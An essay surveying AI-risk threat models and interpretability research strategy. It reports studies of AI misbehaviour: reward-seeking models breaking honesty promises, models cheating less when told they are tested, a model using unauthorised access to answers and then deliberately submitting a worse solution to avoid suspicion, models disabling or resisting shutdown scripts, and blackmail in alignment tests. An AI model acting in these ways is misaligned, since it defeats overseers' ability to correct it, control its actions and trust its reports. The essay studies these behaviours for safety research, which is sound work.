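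One sceptic asked whether this meant worrying about a machine that someone had imagined because it was worrying. The complaint would be fair if no evidence could count against Byrnes, but several kinds could. If language models reached AGI first, his development model would matter much less, because anyone who built brain-like AI later would do so in a world that already had powerful AI. Neuroscience might show that brains don't learn the way he supposes. Researchers can also build small agents of the right kind and see whether they pursue unintended goals, though small agents might behave differently from powerful ones. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna attributed about 60 per cent of her view of AI risk to conceptual arguments and 40 per cent to empirical examples. On that weighting, tests of current systems should change a researcher's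 confidence but not settle the question.

### Dangers without a single culprit

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment because he thinks it draws attention to the wrong thing. Once AI systems act as agents, people will misuse them mainly by giving them tasks to carry out on their own. What follows looks much as it would if the AI had chosen the task itself. Many of the defences are also similar. Developers can use much of the same equipment to monitor users and AI systems. Finding a deceptively aligned AI resembles finding one with a hidden backdoor, since certain inputs radically change the behaviour of both.

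Ngo argued that, for governments, who the actor is often matters more than the category of threat. If terrorists are the main biological threat, publishing powerful AI models looks dangerous. But militaries have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, and a state will have its own AI whatever anyone publishes. If states are the main threat, open models might help defence more than attack. Ngo proposed a replacement category, the "misaligned coalition", which is a group of humans and AIs that tries to gain power illegitimately, whoever is in charge.

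DeepMind's 2025 plan keeps the old division between misuse and misalignment because it groups risks by their remedies, so the case for the division depends on how much those remedies overlap. Ngo seems right that they overlap for monitoring and limits on access, which can work even if no one knows whether a human or a training error turned the AI against its developer. Better feedback in training can teach an AI to do what its user intends, but that doesn't protect against a user who intends harm, so researchers who design training methods still need the distinction.

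A misaligned coalition also needs a member, human or AI, who is trying to gain power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a danger that doesn't require one. As AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, institutions depend less on human work and cooperation, and so have less reason to serve human interests. People could lose their influence through ordinary incentives, without a sudden advance in AI or an openly hostile system. The paper's proposed remedies include international coordination, regulation and major changes to society, along with research to support them. A researcher who started from the threat of a single deceptive AI would be unlikely to propose these remedies.

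Accounts in which humans lose power gradually also rest on assumptions that are open to challenge. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such accounts, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans steadily lose power. Their proponents therefore have to explain why that progress would continue while society was changing so much.

Defenders of the power-seeking threat model reply differently, arguing that people can repair a bad system, even one they depend on, unless something resists the repair. For example, YouTube's recommendation algorithm began by maximising clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback. On this account, a slow failure would become permanent only if the AI systems involved were protecting their own position, which would make it a form of misaligned power-seeking.

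The YouTube example is weaker than it looks, because the company still had the authority and reasons to change its algorithm. Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing that kind of influence. Competition might also favour AI systems that gain power, much as it favours profitable firms, even if none of the systems planned to. One could still call the result power-seeking, but a researcher who searched each network for a plan to take over would find none. So even if the defenders are right about what makes a failure permanent, they haven't shown that work on individual systems would prevent it.

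### DeepMind's 2022 model against later evidence

DeepMind's consensus threat model is specific enough for later evidence to count against parts of it. Its assumptions about how AI would be developed have held up fairly well. The systems that worried researchers in 2026 were still large language models trained further with reinforcement learning, and it had become standard for them to reason in writing, a form of the scratchpad that the team expected to encourage planning. But the team's emphasis on human feedback now looks dated, because automated graders checked the answers in the training behind the most revealing experiments.

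Those experiments concern reward-seeking, in which a model tries to satisfy its grader instead of doing what its developers intended. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two motives produce the same results. To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that liked a certain coding style and users who liked the opposite. For the other copy, the researchers swapped the preferences. They then measured

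gap = *R*₁ − *R*₂

where *R*₁ is how often the first copy used the style and *R*₂ is how often the second did. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. The researchers first tried this on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40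 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents, so most of the change was the drop after it read that the grader rewarded honesty. In a separate experiment, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests showed an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

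This work meets several of the demands in *Lessons from a Chimp*. It has a control condition, counts how often the behaviour occurs instead of quoting the most striking examples, and includes tests in which the only conflict is over something harmless, such as quotation marks. It also supports the first step of DeepMind's risk model, that training can produce a system with the wrong aim. The experiments don't show how much specification gaming and goal misgeneralization each contributed. They cover a narrow range of tasks, mostly coding, and safety training might have changed the results.

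This is also the shift away from human-like behaviour that Salib and Goldstein thought reinforcement learning might cause. But a model that pursues good marks is quite different from the misaligned consequentialist that DeepMind's team described. Its goals may not extend beyond the current task, as Shah expects. Højmark and colleagues can't tell whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and only the second would be deceptive alignment.

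Some ingredients of deceptive alignment have appeared without researchers trying to produce them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a language model that occasionally considered how its actions might affect its later training. For example, it reasoned that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely in future. The tests didn't mention training or future models, so the complaint about menacing cover stories has little force here. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but a system with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them. However, the evidence comes from reading transcripts, and the researchers could only guess that the reasoning developed from reward-seeking.

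There are also early signs that models behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice called this work very tentative. Fable 5.2 may simply have taken the sentence as a hint to behave, and cheating on a task is very different from planning a takeover.

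The DeepMind team's assumption that developers can't easily look inside an AI has held up less well. Højmark and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where the model never mentioned one. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, changing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour. But these tools detect something much simpler than a hidden long-term goal. Even written reasoning can be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that some models reasoned so elaborately about tests and graders that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training.

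Nobody has yet tested the claim that training tends to produce long-term planners, which Krakovna also considered uncertain. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Applying it to long-term planning could in principle help test the claim.

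The final steps, in which a system seeks power on a large scale and society fails to respond, also remain untested. In the closest case that Højmark and colleagues mention, Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In this instance, Anthropic noticed the warning and published it.

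## Starting from a theory of change, basic understanding or general tools

Researchers who distrust detailed accounts of catastrophe still have to choose what to work on. Some build general tools, some work backwards from a way to improve the outcome, and some try to understand AI systems better before deciding which risks are most serious. People have defended mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computations, on all three grounds. Researchers with different reasons can run similar experiments, but their reasons affect which experiment they run next and when they give up.

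### Tools for any future

In 2021 Nanda thought that many rough arguments, rather than one decisive one, favoured interpretability whatever the scenario. Developers could look for the hidden goal if the danger was deceptive alignment, or check which concept the network had learned if it was Shah's bad generalization. Somebody who chooses projects this way asks how many plausible futures a tool would help in, and doesn't have to decide which is most likely.

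Having many arguments helps most when each can fail without the others. These mostly assume that the tools will keep working on systems far more capable than today's, so the arguments could all fail at once.

Soares made roughly this objection in 2022, when he reviewed the field's research plans and concluded that most of them missed the hardest part of the problem, which he calls the sharp left turn. He thought interpretability could solve that part only under three conditions. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the AI's abilities had leapt ahead. The AI's design would have to make it unusually easy to aim the AI at a concept the developers chose. And the tools would have to reveal enough about an alien mind for developers to aim it. Soares doubted all three. Discussing a related plan, he imagined researchers scanning the brains of mammals throughout evolution.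 They decode the visual cortex and keep up well as far as the primates, but then one species invents language and starts reasoning about topology, which their tools can't read.

He still wanted humanity to put more effort into interpretability, because better tools would help whatever plan eventually dealt with the hard part. He objected only to treating the tools as that plan.

His objection is only as strong as the case for a sharp left turn, and DeepMind's reviewers had found little direct argument for one. But it shows that nobody can call a tool robustly good without some list of dangers, because a tool that helps in nine scenarios out of ten still leaves most of the risk unaddressed if that risk is in the tenth.

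Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made a more practical criticism in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He went through the ways Nanda had suggested the research could help and found nearly all of them weak. He thought that catching deception by looking inside a model was infeasible, and that too many newcomers were choosing interpretability over other safety work. Anthropic later detected a model's awareness of its grader by looking inside it, which counts somewhat against his view, though nobody has yet found a hidden plan this way.

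### From a distant goal to a measured result

Nanda became more sceptical, telling Wiblin in 2025 that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. That December his team, by then at DeepMind, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) why they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They now begin with a theory of change, then look for a problem that suits their skills and whose solution would help lead to a good outcome.

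Much of their reasoning came from a disappointing year with sparse autoencoders. At any point in its work, a network's internal state is a long list of numbers, called its activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite that list, *x*, as a combination of simpler parts:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a direction that researchers hope matches one recognisable concept, and each *a* is how strongly that concept is present. Training keeps almost all the *a*s at zero so that people can interpret the few that are not.

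For the first half of 2024, the team measured progress by how closely the right-hand side matched *x* for a given number of non-zero terms. They improved this score but couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the method to be useful. When researchers made the autoencoders larger, they found new concepts in what had previously been the error, so the error wasn't just noise.

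The team learned much more once they tried to do something with the technique. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few of these readable concepts would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Attempts to remove specific knowledge from a model also went badly. In one study by other researchers, sparse autoencoders did better at detecting personal information, but they still lost when the data was all in English.

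Sparse autoencoders were much better at turning up surprises. Researchers studying why models invent facts stumbled on internal signals for whether a model had any information about a person or thing. Strengthening one signal made the model invent answers instead of saying it didn't know, and strengthening another made it answer "I don't know" to easy questions. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders were pretty great for coming up with unexpected hypotheses. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, much simpler methods worked better. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, and doubted that it could have made that decision confidently from the reconstruction score alone.

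In the new procedure, researchers start with a theory of change, choose an intermediate goal that would advance it (the team's "North Star"), and then find a proxy task they can attempt and measure on current models.

| Theory of change | Intermediate goal | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Find out how aligned future models are | Stop models acting differently when tested | Suppress behaviour caused by test-awareness in a current model |
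| Catch an AI that is scheming | Identify hidden goals in powerful systems | Give a model a known hidden goal and see whether researchers who haven't been told it can find it |
| Control what models learn from further training | Stop a model learning from a misleading cue that developers can't remove from the data | Train on data in which every example contains the cue, and prevent the model from learning it without changing the data |

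The first row comes from work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team recorded its activations on a prompt suggesting a test and on one suggesting a real user, and took the difference:

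*v* = *x*(test) − *x*(real user)

When they subtracted this "steering vector" from the model's activations and reran the tests, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. One pair of prompts was enough to get this result, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

The rise from 0 to 8 per cent could have another explanation. If *v* also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. Nanda's team didn't think this had happened, but said it was important to check. They also thought the tests were contrived, and that the model might have been recognising fiction rather than tests.

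The example also fits the procedure poorly. Lindsey's project began when somebody wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use, and the model blackmailed more. Several other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without increasing blackmail, so the researchers had to keep experimenting to understand what was going on. Aiming for a higher rate of blackmail would have been a mistake, since they were trying to measure that rate honestly. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not especially helpful along the way. Nanda's team replied that Lindsey's group has unusually good research taste and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

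They do leave room for curiosity. A researcher can explore freely in a setting that is likely to matter, such as a deployed model's real misbehaviour, for a period fixed in advance, ideally two weeks. The researcher then has to confirm the insight on a proxy task, even if the task is only to predict correctly what an intervention will do. Someone who can't do this yet can have one extension, also of fixed length, and should then try something else.

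Starting from the goal can also show that a problem doesn't need interpretability. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when it had been asked to allow the shutdown. They read its written reasoning and found that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

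### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

The main danger of this approach is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly think "I should lie now". It could score very well on a test set and still miss any real strategic deception. The hidden-goal task in the table had a milder version of this problem. Some of the data available to the investigators contained obviously suspicious training documents, so a team could succeed with a clever search and learn little about finding a goal that nobody had written down.

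To guard against this, the team tells researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxy tasks, try their methods on different kinds of data, and ask what they would miss by watching only one number. It also tells them to drop a task if success would no longer convince them that they were closer to the intermediate goal. If no decent proxy exists yet, the team usually recommends waiting for more capable models.

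These are sensible habits, but they depend on researchers noticing the drift. The goal concerns systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can directly measure the gap between it and the proxy. Researchers have to estimate the gap from a view of how future systems will differ, which requires at least part of a threat model. A disagreement under the team's post is an example. One way to extract a secret from a model is to force its answer to begin with words like "My secret plan is" and let it continue. This works surprisingly well today. A commenter objected that smarter models will recognise the trick, so researchers should prefer to study models deliberately trained to be suspicious of it. The team is warier of such artificial models because their quirks may not carry over to real ones. Both sides accept the need for proxy tasks but disagree about which future AI the tasks should resemble.

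*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) makes a different objection, that interpretability research is judged both by how much it improves understanding and by how much it improves some safety measure, and the second standard tends to displace the first. Researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals and then have to compete with methods that skip it. The work that continues is whatever performs best on the safety measure, even though it may not have taught anyone anything. The paper's example is a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The method's developers concede that it could describe structure that isn't there, so it offers little understanding and could also mislead anyone who uses it as a safety monitor.

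DeepMind's rules allow for some of this. A project that aims at understanding doesn't have to beat simple alternatives, as long as it makes a prediction that could have failed and concerns something relevant to safety. But the team also thinks most insights about current models will be of little direct use later, and that the lasting contribution is usually a method. Methods have to beat the simple alternatives, so the critic is probably right that work on methods will get more encouragement than work aimed at understanding.

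### Understanding first

Commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo argued that thinking about theories of change, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He suggested that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the greatest breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories.

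This is a good argument against requiring every researcher to have a theory of change. It helps much less in choosing a project, because we hear about Newton but not about the many curious people whose questions led nowhere. Nanda's team accepted that some fraction of the field should do undirected science, and that their own time limits might prevent some breakthroughs. They expected such work to attract too many people anyway, because researchers enjoy it.

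Shah replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. He thought that much current work, such as monitoring models' written reasoning, could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps without anyone knowing in advance that it would. Ngo clarified that he didn't think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. He thought that engineering approaches reduce risk only if people get lucky, and that they can easily backfire, whereas if a scientific approach succeeds, people know in advance that it has worked. Mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to pursue goals, were nearly the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. Shah answered that almost anything can backfire and that the expected benefit is still substantial. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had driven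 most of the AI progress that created the danger, which is a fair reason to doubt that basic science is the safe choice.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives the best defence of aiming for complete understanding. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, argued that behaviour alone may not distinguish a scheming model from an honest one. He compared studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models. Developers have some chance of knowing when a safety technique will stop working only if they know why it works, rather than having just found it by trial and error.

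Gao denied that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can write an explanation of when part of a network becomes active, replace the real activity with what the explanation predicts, and see whether the network performs as well as before. They can also isolate a circuit, the parts thought to produce a behaviour, and disrupt everything else. On the strictest versions of these tests, every existing technique scores zero. Gao considered this a sign of how much room there is to improve, but it also shows that the field still has far to go.

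He could point to progress on weaker tests. In 2022 researchers explained one simple language behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Those heads have over 1,500 channels in total (64 each), and the explanation left out other large parts of the network. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they train new, sparser models that are easier to understand. Gao accepts that this method can't itself scale to the largest systems, but he hopes it will lead to a fully understood equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which would help researchers understand the next model.

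The first commenter on Gao's essay argued that full understanding is impossible. A large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and even answering one question with certainty would mean ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. Researchers could settle for good but imperfect explanations, although networks often compensate when someone disables a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Researchers who do settle for them are already close to the pragmatic position. The same commenter wanted ambitious work to continue because it seemed more likely to apply to very different AI systems. DeepMind's team also calls it one bet among several, to be judged by what it lets people do.

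Time is the hardest constraint on this bet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for something like an MRI scan of an AI model before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. If that takes ten years and dangerous systems take three, a complete theory will arrive too late to help with the first of them. But Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, described the field's pace of technical innovation as incredible and said its success stories were multiplying fast.

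A threat model can also be a reason to do foundational research. John Wentworth's search for a format that all intelligent systems use for concepts was one of the few plans Soares reviewed that he thought addressed the real problem. Soares thought Wentworth's guess was wrong. But if it were right, people could still identify an AI's concepts after a sharp left turn, when Soares feared ordinary interpretability tools would fail to do so.

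Conceptual work can reach companies fairly quickly if it fits something they already want to do. Shah has given a talk, "How to theorize so empiricists will listen", for people who want their safety research adopted. He told Wiblin that Redwood Research's work on AI control, which means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned, had probably been the most useful outside work for DeepMind. DeepMind had always intended to monitor its models. Redwood contributed a distinction between models developers can trust and models they can't, and a way to compare the safety and usefulness of different monitoring arrangements.

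### An illustrative calculation

Simple arithmetic can show when a specific threat model is worth betting on. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a targeted project is worth 10 if its threat model is right and 1 if it is wrong, while a general tool is worth 4 either way. If the threat model has probability *p*, the targeted project is worth on average

10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*

which is more than 4 only if *p* is greater than one third.

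That threshold is high if *p* is the probability that an entire threat model is right. If exactly one of five equally likely threat models were right, a project aimed at any one of them would be worth only 2.8. But threat models overlap, and *p* only needs to be the probability that the part a project relies on is right. For work on detecting deception, *p* is the chance that AI systems will deceive people in a way the work could detect.

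The value of 4 for the general tool is also open to dispute. Soares might say that such a tool is worth least in the scenario that matters most. If it were worth 2 when the threat model was right, the targeted project would be the better choice at any probability above 3 in 11, or about 27 per cent.

The calculation also leaves out the value of learning whether the threat model is right. At a probability of 30 per cent, the general tool is slightly better, at 4 against 3.7. If an experiment could first settle the question, researchers could choose the better project in each case and expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. The experiment would therefore be worth up to 1.8, the gain over choosing the general tool now. Real experiments are rarely so conclusive, but even a weak one may be worth doing before a team commits to a project for years.

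A field also doesn't have to put everyone on one project. At exactly one third, the two projects are equally good. If half of a team can achieve seven tenths of what the whole team would, splitting the team between the projects yields 5.6, compared with 4 for putting everyone on either one. The best choice for the next researcher then depends on what others are already doing. Nanda's team thinks that most of the interpretability field still favours curiosity-driven science, so the next person should probably be more pragmatic, though they found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded.
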